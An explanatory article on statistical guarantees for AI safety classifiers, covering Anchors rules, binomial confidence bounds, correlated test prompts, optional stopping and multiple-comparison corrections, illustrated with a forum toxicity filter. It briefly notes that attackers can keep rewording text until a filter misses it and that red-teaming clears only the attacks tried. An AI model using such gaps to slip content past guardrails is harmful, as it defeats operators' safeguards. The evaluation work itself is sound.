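# Statistical guarantees about how safety classifiers treat unseen inputs

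## What safety classifiers decide and what a guarantee about them can say

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model that labels a text as harmful or harmless so that a system can block it or let it through. Websites run these models on reader comments, and AI companies run them on the requests people send to chatbots and on the replies. All of these classifiers make mistakes. A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful texts it allows, and its over-blocking rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks.

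Nobody can run a classifier in advance on every text it will meet, so analysts draw a sample, count how often the classifier behaves as expected, and use the count to make a statement about unseen texts. For example, they might state that the miss rate is at most 10%, and give the probability that this is wrong. Such a statement, together with its assumptions, is called a certificate. The best-known method of this kind is the Anchors algorithm, which searches for if-then rules about a classifier's decisions and estimates how often each rule holds. A mathematically sound certificate can still be of little use to an operator (the company or site that runs the classifier), usually because it bounds something other than what the operator cares about.

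### From a text to a decision

Most safety classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a fairly small one, with 3 billion parameters, that takes a text or image together with a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the content promotes violence. The model computes one number for the answer "yes" and another for "no", z_yes and z_no, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

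s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A score above 0.5 counts as a violation. Since s is exactly 0.5 when the two numbers are equal, this threshold selects whichever answer the model rates as more likely. The question is part of the input because operators disagree about what is harmful. A text that is fine in a tool for security researchers may be harmful on a mental health platform.

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free service for developers that returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each of 13 categories of harm, plus one overall flag. In the guide's example, the model flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

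The operator decides what happens when a text gets a high score. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a page of older documentation for a comment platform, gives a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above the threshold, the platform withholds it and sends it to a moderator. The scores came from Perspective API, a long-running toxicity filter. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

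Many deployed guardrails return only a flag or a coarse severity level, with no score, as Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. Their paper uses a general-purpose language model that reads a written policy and answers BLOCK or ALLOW, so an operator who wants different behaviour has to rewrite the policy.

If a classifier has a threshold, moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on top of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Their precision and recall figures imply that at a threshold of 0.48 it blocked 86 of the harmful texts and 6 of the harmless ones. At 0.13 it blocked all 100 harmful texts and 59 harmless ones. Any statement about the classifier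 is therefore about one threshold, and also about one version. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

### A blocked comment and a two-word rule

Suppose a music forum runs a toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.8. Under a concert video, someone comments, "You killed it last night, that solo was sick." The filter gives the comment a score of 0.91, so the forum blocks it. After the poster complains, an analyst runs many variants of the comment through the filter and infers a rule that the filter blocks comments containing both "killed" and "sick", more or less regardless of the other words.

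Rules of this form come from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. In their example, a model classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the words "not" and "bad" suffice for that result. They measure how good a rule is by its precision. Write x for the original text, f(x) for the classifier's decision on it, and A for the rule. Let z be a variant drawn at random from some process D that generates texts, restricted to those that satisfy the rule. Then

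prec(A) = Pr( f(z) = f(x) ), with z drawn from D(· | A)

A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original input. If the estimated precision is above a chosen level, usually 95%, the rule is called an anchor. A rule's coverage is the share of all inputs to which it applies.

The formula compares the classifier's decisions with each other, regardless of whether any of the texts is harmful. This often causes confusion because "precision" has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, the share of blocked texts that are harmful. The two values can be completely different. Suppose moderators read all 200,000 comments posted on the forum in a year and find that every comment containing both "killed" and "sick" was praise.

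| Comments | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both words | 0 | 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| All others | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 188,990 | 199,000 |
| Whole forum | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 189,000 | 200,000 |

The filter blocks 990 of the 1,000 comments that the rule describes, so the rule has a precision of 99%, but all 990 blocks are mistakes. The filter's results over the whole forum look respectable, with a classifier precision of 90% (9,000 of 10,000 blocked comments were harmful), a miss rate of 10% and an over-blocking rate of about 0.5%. Yet nearly all the comments it wrongly blocks are ones that the rule describes. If the filter's developers taught it to recognise musicians' slang, it would make fewer of these mistakes, and the rule's precision would fall sharply.

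*A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of Anchors on text, gives an even simpler example, a classifier that labels a review positive whenever the words "very" and "good" both occur. Given "Food is very good!", Anchors returns exactly those two words. This rule describes the classifier perfectly, including on "The service was very slow and nothing tasted good", a negative review that the classifier would also label positive.

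Rule precision is still useful, because a rule that holds 99% of the time is good evidence of what drives a decision. That evidence can show that a model relies on something it shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues ran Anchors on a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. One of the rules Anchors produced for a prediction of re-arrest combined being male, black and unmarried with having a few prior offences and a crime that was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

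Reported results can also measure agreement where a reader might expect accuracy. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports on a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so if the classifier misses some kind of harm, the figure is the same whether or not Claude catches it. Claude could plausibly catch harm that the classifier misses, since the method has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had not.

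### Three kinds of claim

The analyst's rule supports a claim of consistency, meaning that the classifier nearly always makes the same decision on inputs that satisfy the rule. The forum can use this to tell the poster why the comment was removed, predict how the filter will treat similar comments, and consider an exception for the two words. The claim is easy to support because the analyst needs only the filter's answers, and nobody has to judge whether a variant is harmful. But the claim is narrow, since the rule covers only 1,000 of 200,000 comments and gives no prediction when either word is missing.

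An operator who wants to know how much harm gets through needs a claim about error rates, such as that the filter allows at most 10% of harmful comments. A forum that expects 10,000 harmful comments a year could then plan for up to about 1,000 to get through and staff its moderation team accordingly. Jawad and colleagues certify claims of this type. To do this, someone has to assemble a calibration set, meaning labelled inputs that the operator keeps apart from training and uses only to set or certify the classifier. These labels can be wrong. *Shieldstral* reports that many public safety datasets mark harmless texts as harmful or the reverse, and describes discarding examples where a language model disagreed with the label. If the labels follow a different policy from the forum's, the guarantee will apply to that other policy.

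A bound on the average error rate can also hold while the rate for one group is much higher. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) examines the published results of a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Suppose the images tagged as showing Black children made up one in ten of all abuse images, and the classifier caught 88% of the rest. It would detect about 85% overall, so a certificate for a miss rate of at most 20% would be correct even though the classifier missed about 39% of the images in that group. An operator who wants a guarantee for a particular group has to bound the error rate for that group.

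A low average error rate is weak protection against people who are trying to get past a filter. If the filter misses 10% of harmful comments, a determined poster can keep rewording a comment until the filter misses it. Jawad and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover attackers who adapt. Against them, an operator would want a worst-case guarantee that the classifier never errs within some region of inputs, so that it would block any harmful wording the poster chose from that region. Such a region is hard to define for text because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sentences. Kezins and colleagues instead drew their regions around the classifier's internal representations of known harmful texts. They tested three classifiers, and every box-shaped region contained points that the classifier would allow, so none of the three got the guarantee.

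### What a certificate has to state

Whichever claim it supports, a certificate can be judged only if it states five items: the quantity bounded, the target distribution (the inputs the classifier will receive in use, which the claim is about), the sampling distribution (the process that generated the inputs used for the analyst's counts), the bound, and the failure probability δ. For the music forum, these items might be as follows, first for the two-word rule and then for an error-rate claim about the same filter.

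| Item | Two-word rule | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Share of comments with "killed" and "sick" that the filter blocks at threshold 0.8 | Share of harmful comments that the filter allows at threshold 0.8 |
| Target distribution | Comments with both words that members will post next year | Harmful comments that members will post next year |
| Sampling distribution | Variants of the blocked comment: a program keeps the two words and replaces others | Random draws from last year's comments that moderators labelled harmful |
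| Bound | At least 95% | At most 15% |
| Failure probability δ | 5% | 5% |

The last two rows measure different things, though people often confuse them, especially in the rule's column, where the figures are 95% precision and a 5% failure probability. The precision bound means that the filter blocks at least 95% of the comments that satisfy the rule. By chance, a sample can contain too many variants that the filter blocks, which makes the computed bound too high. The failure probability, δ, limits how often this produces a false bound. With δ at 5%, an analyst who repeated the whole procedure many times would get a false bound in at most 5% of the repetitions, but could not tell whether any particular certificate was one of them.

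The more serious weakness is usually the gap between the target distribution and the sampling distribution. Replacing words in the blocked comment produces sentences like "You killed it last Tuesday, that drummer was sick." But forum members might also write "The landlord killed the heating and now half the band is sick", and the filter may well treat that differently. The failure probability covers only bad luck in drawing from the sampling distribution. Applying the guarantee to next year's comments requires a further assumption, which has to be defended separately. AI 800-3, the guidance on AI evaluation from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy over the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without deciding which of the two they mean.

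The certificates of Jawad and colleagues include all five items. The quantity is the share of attacks that the guardrail misses, the bound is 10%, 20% or 30% depending on the experiment, and δ is 10%. Jawad and colleagues assume that the sampling and target distributions are the same, with every example drawn independently. They also state that a change in the mix of attacks, the users, or the judging model would void the certificate.

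Published performance figures seldom go this far. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one number per category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Each number summarizes precision and recall across all possible thresholds, measured on datasets available when the model was released in September 2024. A developer can see from these numbers that the model is weaker on threats than on sexual content, but can't use them to calculate a miss rate on the music forum in 2026, because they come without a threshold, a margin of error or any stated link to a particular site's traffic.

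A worst-case guarantee sets the bound at zero errors and covers every point in the region, however unlikely that point is to occur. It has no failure probability because it is proved. The region can still depend on a sample. Kezins and colleagues built theirs from 10,000 harmful texts, and they note that the certificate does not cover types of harm absent from those texts.

### Why testing cannot show that no failure exists

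A filter that passes thorough testing may still have failures. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming*, testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never prove that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for functions with a finite set of possible inputs, since one can try them all. Comments of limited length are finite in number, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still so numerous that any test leaves nearly all of them unexamined.

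A filter that misses some harmful comments can easily get a clean test result. If it misses one in 100, a test on 100 randomly chosen harmful comments has a 37% chance of finding no misses (0.99 to the power of 100). If it misses one in 10,000, the chance is 99%.

Kezins and colleagues' largest classifier, built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, blocked all 100 harmful texts in its test at a threshold of 0.80. When they then ran it on 10,000 known-harmful texts from the same dataset, its lowest score was 0.003, so it would have let that text through. The perfect test result was partly due to their having chosen the threshold by looking at the scores of the same 100 test texts.

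Red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful material past a classifier, finds failures that random testing would take far longer to find. But as Kezins and colleagues observe, a clean result rules out only the attacks that someone tried. Red-teaming also doesn't provide a failure rate, because red-teamers choose attempts that seem likely to succeed, not a random sample of inputs the classifier will receive.

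Random testing can make frequent failures implausible. Even if the forum's filter blocked all of 1,000 randomly drawn harmful comments, it might still have a flaw that nobody has seen. But a filter with a true miss rate of 1% would pass that test only about once in 23,000 attempts.

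## How a count of sampled cases becomes a bound

The analyst knows a filter's test result and has to infer its miss rate. If the miss rate were known, the analyst could calculate the filter's chance of passing the test.

The usual method treats each sampled input as the toss of a biased coin. For the music forum's two-word rule, each toss is one variant of the blocked comment, and it is a failure if the filter allows it. The probability of a failure, p, is unknown, and the rule's precision is 1 − p. After testing n variants and finding k failures, the analyst wants an upper limit on p that is rarely wrong. The same arithmetic works for a miss rate, where each toss is a harmful comment and is a failure if the filter allows it.

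In this model p is the same on every toss, and no toss affects another. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the model's only unverifiable assumption. The forum's analyst is better placed than most to satisfy it, because a program can draw each variant independently. The analyst must also fix the rule, the filter, the threshold and the sample size before seeing any results.

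### When the sample contains no failures

The chance that n tosses produce no failures is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The bound is the failure rate at which this chance equals δ:

(1 − p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n), or n = ln δ / ln(1 − p)

If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would have a chance below δ. An analyst who responds to a clean sample by claiming that the rate is no higher than this will therefore make a false claim with probability below δ, whatever the true rate is. With δ at 5%, the required samples are:

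| Claim | Samples needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Precision of at least 95% | 59 |
| Precision of at least 99% | 299 |
| Precision of at least 99.9% | 2,995 |

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly ln(1/δ)/n, or 3/n when δ is 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful requests. A model that gives no harmful answers to them has a harm rate of at most 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. But a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would also give no harmful answers 59% of the time, so the test can't rule that rate out.

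A test that allows no failures also often rejects good rules. A rule with a true precision of 99% passes 59 variants without a failure only 55% of the time. The analyst can instead plan a larger sample and allow a few failures. One failure in 93 variants, two in 124 or three in 153 would each show a precision of at least 95%. With 153 variants and up to three failures allowed, the 99% rule passes 93% of the time.

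### Three bounds for a sample with failures

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the zero-failure formula to any count. It is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures equals δ:

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tosses fail. Statistical software can solve the equation in one line. For 8 failures in 400 samples, `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.95, 9, 392)` in Python returns 0.0358. The arguments 9 and 392 are k + 1 and n − k.

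The second bound replaces the sum with a simpler expression that is never smaller. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The observed failure rate is q = k/n, where k is the number of failures in n sampled cases. If the true failure rate p is above q, the chance of k or fewer failures is at most exp(−n · KL(q‖p)). The upper bound on p, with confidence 1 − δ, is the value above q at which KL(q‖p) = ln(1/δ)/n.

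Hoeffding's bound simplifies once more. Since KL(q‖p) is always at least 2(p − q)², substituting the square gives a formula that anyone can work out on a calculator:

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Langford derives the bounds in this order, and each simplification can only loosen the result. Suppose the analyst draws 400 variants and the filter allows 8 of them. The table gives the results at a δ of 5% and, for comparison, the normal approximation found in many textbooks.

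| Method | Upper limit on failure rate, 8 in 400 | Precision at least | Upper limit on failure rate, 0 in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0.75% |
| KL | 4.2% | 95.8% | 0.75% |
| Hoeffding | 8.1% | 91.9% | 6.1% |
| Normal approximation | 3.2% | 96.8% | 0% |

On the same data, the first two bounds show that the rule's precision is above 95%, but Hoeffding's does not. Hoeffding's margin depends only on the sample size. It is 6.1 points whether none of the 400 variants fail or half do, because it allows for the variability of a fair coin. Even if none fail, the analyst needs ln(20)/(2 × 0.05²), or 600, samples to get the margin down to five points, while the exact calculation needs only 59.

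The difference is much smaller when failures are common. Langford's example is a weather classifier that is wrong on 38 days out of 100. Hoeffding's bound gives a range of 26% to 50% for its true error rate, and the exact method gives 30% to 47%. But safety classifiers and anchors are supposed to fail rarely, and Hoeffding's bound is loosest compared with the exact method when failures are rare.

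All three bounds require independent tosses. Clopper–Pearson also requires yes-or-no outcomes, while the other two work for any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the filter's average score. Hoeffding is useful for planning a sample before anyone knows how many failures to expect. There is little reason to use it for reporting a yes-or-no count, since Jawad and colleagues prove that the Clopper–Pearson bound is never looser.

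The normal approximation assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a sample contains no failures, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the true failure rate is exactly zero.

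Bowyer and colleagues also consider Clopper–Pearson too wide, and recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal approximation. Their advice is reasonable for error bars on a benchmark score but less convincing for a certificate, because these intervals are accurate on average over many possible true rates, while a certificate's stated confidence must hold at every one. With no failures in 59 samples, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 4.4%. But a filter with a true failure rate of 4.5% has a 6.6% chance of showing no failures in 59 samples, so the bound is wrong more often than the stated 5%.

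### What the failure probability refers to

Suppose the analyst gets 59 clean variants and certifies a precision of at least 95%, with δ at 5%. Here δ concerns only the draw of the 59 variants. It is not the chance that the filter will allow the next variant, which is p. If the draw was misleading, the certificate is false and remains false however many comments the forum later receives.

The chance of a false certificate depends on the rule's true precision. If the precision is 94%, all 59 variants come up clean 2.6% of the time, and the analyst then wrongly certifies that it is at least 95%. If the precision is 99%, the certificate is true. The δ of 5% is an upper bound on the chance of a false certificate, whatever the true precision.

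The share of certificates that are true can be well below 95%. Suppose the analyst tests 1,000 rules, of which 900 have a precision of 94% and 100 have a precision of 99%. About 23 of the worse rules and 55 of the better ones will pass. Roughly 30% of the certificates are then false, although the test worked as designed and rejected more than 97% of the bad rules. To get the probability that a particular certificate is true, the analyst would need to know how common good rules were before testing. Bayesian methods take this prior information as an input, but the bounds above don't use it.

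Jawad and colleagues checked their δ of 10% by repeating the whole procedure 50 times for a guardrail with a target miss rate of 20%. Each time, they split the examples into new training, calibration and test sets. The method certified a guardrail in 49 runs, and the miss rate on the test set was below 20% in all 49. The runs were not independent because they drew on the same pool of examples, but the result is consistent with a conservative bound.

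### Near-duplicate prompts

The easiest way to get a large sample is to write templates and fill each one in many ways. The analyst might write 50 sentences like "You killed it last [day], that [instrument] was sick" and make 20 versions of each. That gives 1,000 variants, but if the filter blocks one version of a sentence, it will probably block the other 19 too.

Statisticians measure this with the within-cluster correlation, ρ. At 0, two versions of one template are no more alike in their results than versions of different templates. At 1, all versions of a template get the same result. If a single result has variance σ², the sum of m results from one template has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because every pair of results adds a shared part. That is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance of m independent results. Dividing the sample size by this factor, known as the design effect, gives the effective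 sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 versions per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 variants carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. Writing more versions of the same 50 templates adds little, since even a million variants would match no more than 100 independent ones.

Correlations this high occur in practice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 for a small language model solving school mathematics problems made from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation was about 0.9 in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance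 benchmark with about 45 questions generated from each rule. The correct error margin was 7.5 points, compared with a naive margin of 1.2.

Other groupings matter much less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that tasks from the same project had a typical correlation under 0.04. An analyst therefore has to measure the correlation rather than borrow a standard value.

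Asking a model about the same text repeatedly adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same language model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because it describes variance and is not an actual number of tosses. If the filter in the forum's example blocks all 1,000 variants, treating them as independent gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.3%, while treating them as 95 independent ones gives 3.1%. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. With a correlation of 0.5, this model gives a limit of 1.7%. But the correlation must come from another source, because a sample without failures has no variation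 to estimate it from.

The safest option is to count each template once. For a clean sample, this works however correlated the variants are, provided that the templates are independent draws. Fifty clean templates give an upper limit of 5.8%, so the 1,000 variants don't establish a precision of 95%. Testing one variant from each of 59 templates would have been enough to establish it, if all 59 were clean.

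For samples that do contain failures, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the sample itself. On one reading-comprehension test, these were three times as large as the naive ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates the calculation. However, the method needs a fair number of clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were still too narrow in small samples. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier data and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With 10 templates of 10 problems each, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score from 54% to 93%.

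Readers can apply these corrections only if developers publish the details. Kaur cites a disclosure about Anthropic's Claude 2, an older model, which gave a problematic answer to 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt but reported only the number of prompts. The count bounds the share of problematic prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, but it doesn't show how often a user would receive a problematic answer. Kaur reviewed nine such disclosures from leading developers, and none reported how strongly the results were correlated.

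### Stopping when the bound looks good

Suppose an analyst plans to test 59 variants and finds one failure. One failure in 93 is also enough for a 95% certificate, so the obvious next step is to test another 34 and hope that none fail. If there is a second failure, the analyst can extend the test to 124 variants, and after a third, to 153.

Each of these sample sizes is valid if the analyst chooses it in advance, but an analyst who moves to the next size after failing gets another chance to pass. For example, a rule with a true failure rate just over 5%, for which any certificate would be false, passes at 59 variants 4.8% of the time. Allowing an extension to 93 variants raises this to 7.5%, and allowing all three sample sizes raises it to 10.6%, more than twice the stated failure probability.

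The simplest remedy is to schedule the looks and divide δ among them. With four looks at 1.25% each, the total chance of a false certificate stays below 5%. The first look then requires 86 clean variants instead of 59, a modest increase.

An analyst who wants to look after every single result needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a probability of at least 1 − δ of containing the true rate at every sample size at once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work internally, gives a simple one based on Hoeffding's bound. It assigns a share of the failure probability to each sample size n:

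δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares add up to δ. The interval after n results is the observed rate plus or minus √( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) ). *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to evaluate game-playing agents, so an evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

This freedom requires more samples. To get within five percentage points in either direction at a δ of 5%, the simple sequence needs 4,172 samples, while a two-sided Hoeffding interval with a fixed sample size needs 738. Tighter sequences exist, but for a small test of one rule, a few scheduled looks at the data are usually enough.

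### Reporting the best of many candidates

The analyst may have tried other rules before settling on "killed" and "sick". Suppose there were 20 candidates, each with a true precision just under 95%, and each tested on its own 59 variants. Each has a 4.8% chance of a clean result, but the chance that at least one gets it is 63%. If the analyst reports only that rule, the certificate looks the same as if no other rule had been tried.

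The union bound limits the probability that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The Bonferroni correction applies this by testing each of N candidates at a failure probability of δ/N. The chance that any of the N bounds is false is then at most δ, so the analyst can pick whichever candidate looks best.

When an analyst tests N rules, the number of clean variants required per rule grows only with the logarithm of N. A single rule requires 59, while testing 20 rules requires 117 per rule and testing 1,000 requires 194. Alternatively, the analyst can choose one rule by any method and test only that rule on 59 fresh variants, without correcting for the number of rules considered.

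When labelled examples are scarce, the correction for testing several candidates can determine whether any of them passes. Jawad and colleagues tested 20 candidate prompts for a guardrail with a total δ of 10%, so each prompt had to pass at 0.5%. One of their calibration sets contained 149 attacks. To certify a miss rate of at most 10%, a prompt could miss up to 9 of these attacks if it were tested alone, but only 5 as one of 20 candidates. None of the 20 passed with either of the two language models they tried as the judge.

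The analyst has to count every candidate, including those dropped. An operator who tries ten thresholds on the same test set and reports the best has ten candidates. Searching for a rule also involves many comparisons, and *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a forerunner of *Anchors*, used Hoeffding bounds to decide when one condition was better than the others. The simple correction, dividing δ by the number of candidates, requires a complete list before anyone sees the results. Dividing by the number of rules tried is no longer enough if the analyst invents new rules in response to earlier results on the same sample.

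## Finding a rule and estimating its precision: the Anchors algorithm

The bounds in the previous section apply to a given rule, but we first have to find one. "You killed it last night, that solo was sick" has nine words, so a rule could require any of 511 sets of words. For a comment with 30 different words, there are over a billion possible sets. Anchors avoids testing every set by building a rule one word at a time, and it uses most of its test variants on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

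Ribeiro and colleagues look for a rule A whose precision is at least τ. Nobody can calculate that precision exactly, so they ask for it with high probability:

Pr( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

As before, δ covers only the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample of variants. Here it applies to the whole search, which should return a rule with precision below τ in at most a fraction δ of runs.

If several rules qualify, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the largest coverage:

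cov(A) = Pr( z satisfies A ), with z drawn from D

D is the process that generates the variants, so for text, coverage is the share of one comment's variants that the rule applies to. If a program keeps each word of the blocked comment half the time, the rule "killed" and "sick" has a coverage of 25%, although only 0.5% of the forum's comments contain both words. The 25% is useful for comparing rules for the same comment, but it doesn't measure how much of the forum's traffic a rule describes.

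In the 2016 forerunner, *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough, because short rules take less effort to read and usually apply more widely. The 2018 version maximises coverage directly, replaces Hoeffding bounds with the tighter KL bounds, and can develop several rules at once.

### Growing a rule and choosing what to test

The search starts from the empty rule, which requires no words and applies to every variant. Each round tries adding each unused word from the comment to the current rule and picks the candidate with the highest estimated precision. If that candidate meets the condition, the search can stop; otherwise, the next round extends it. The search always ends, because a rule that requires all nine words fits only the original comment and has a precision of 100%.

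Nearly all the computation goes into running variants through the classifier. Testing every candidate rule equally often would waste most of these runs on words that obviously don't matter. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat each round as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines with different unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine, and testing one variant is a pull of its arm, which wins if the filter makes the same decision as on the original comment. The aim is to find the best rule with as few tests as possible.

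Anchors uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). At each step, KL-LUCB tests one variant for each of two candidates: the leader, which has the highest estimated precision, and the challenger, which has the highest upper bound among the rest and so is the most likely to be more precise than estimated. It stops when the challenger's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan found strong evidence that this sampling method beats "racing", which tests all the remaining candidates equally and drops the ones that perform worst.

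The bounds are the KL bounds from the previous section, with a larger allowance for error. If a candidate has matched the original decision in a share p̂ of N variants, its bounds are the lowest and highest values of q that satisfy

N · KL(p̂‖q) ≤ β, where β = ln( k · n · t^γ / δ )

Here n is the number of candidates and t is the number of steps so far, as in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018). *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (2021) gives the usual constants, k = 405.5 and γ = 1.1. A bound for one rule, checked once, would use ln(1/δ), which is 3.0 when δ is 5%. With nine candidates and 739 steps, β is 18.5. It is larger because it accounts for comparing many candidates and checking the results after every step.

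### Two rounds on the blocked comment

Suppose the analyst runs this search on the music forum's comment with δ at 5% and ε at 0.1, keeping only the best candidate after each round. The first round has nine candidates, one for each word. The algorithm tests each once and then takes 739 steps.

| Rule | Variants tested | Blocked | Estimated precision | Bound used for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
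| "killed" | 740 | 547 | 73.9% | At least 63.4% |
| "sick" | 215 | 116 | 54.0% | At most 73.3% |
| Each of the other seven words | 76 | 30 | 39.5% | At most 72.8% |

"Killed" leads throughout, so it is tested at every step, while the other eight words share the challenger's tests. The round ends when the upper bound for "sick" is 9.9 points above the lower bound for "killed", just within the tolerance. The algorithm picks "killed", but its precision is clearly below 95%, so the search continues.

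The second round adds each of the remaining eight words to "killed".

| Rule | Variants tested | Blocked | Estimated precision | Bound used for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "killed" and "sick" | 267 | 261 | 97.8% | At least 88.1% |
| "killed" and each of the other seven words | 39 | 29 | 74.4% | At most 97.9% |

This round needs far fewer variants because the leading pair is further ahead. But the 267 tests have only shown that "killed" and "sick" is about the best pair containing "killed". The lower bound on its precision in the ranking is 88.1%, well short of 95%.

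The search must therefore check the winner against τ separately. The filter has blocked 261 of 267 variants, which gives a lower bound of 94.8% on the rule's precision under the ordinary KL bound for a single rule. This is slightly below τ, so the program tests another 100 variants, and the filter blocks 99 of them. With 360 of 367 variants blocked, the lower bound rises to 95.8%, and the program returns the rule.

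The whole search used 2,127 variants. An analyst who had guessed the rule in advance could have certified it with 59 variants, if the filter had blocked all of them.

### Keeping several candidates

A search that keeps only one rule per round can't undo a bad choice. If it keeps "killed" in the first round but the best anchor is the pair "solo" and "sick", it will never test that pair. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the B best candidates after each round and extends all of them. With B set to 10, the first round on the forum's comment keeps all nine words, so the second round includes all 36 pairs.

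When a rule passes the check, the beam search records it and keeps looking for one with more coverage. Adding a word can only reduce a rule's coverage, so the search discards any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor so far. If the program keeps each word half the time, the two-word rule "killed" and "sick" has a coverage of 25%, and every three-word rule has a coverage of 12.5%. The search therefore ends after the second round.

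The published experiments used B = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, and each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues left studying the effect of changing these settings to future work.

Software often uses other values. Alibi, an open-source library from the company Seldon, includes a version of Anchors. Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed* lists defaults of a beam of 1, a ranking tolerance of 0.15 and a δ of 10%. According to Seldon's *anchor text*, the text version also uses a beam of 1 and stops at the first valid rule, so it does little to maximise coverage. An analyst who reports an anchor "with the default settings" should specify which defaults were used.

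### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee for each round's ranking allows for the tolerance. If A is the chosen candidate and A* is the one with the highest true precision, then

Pr( prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

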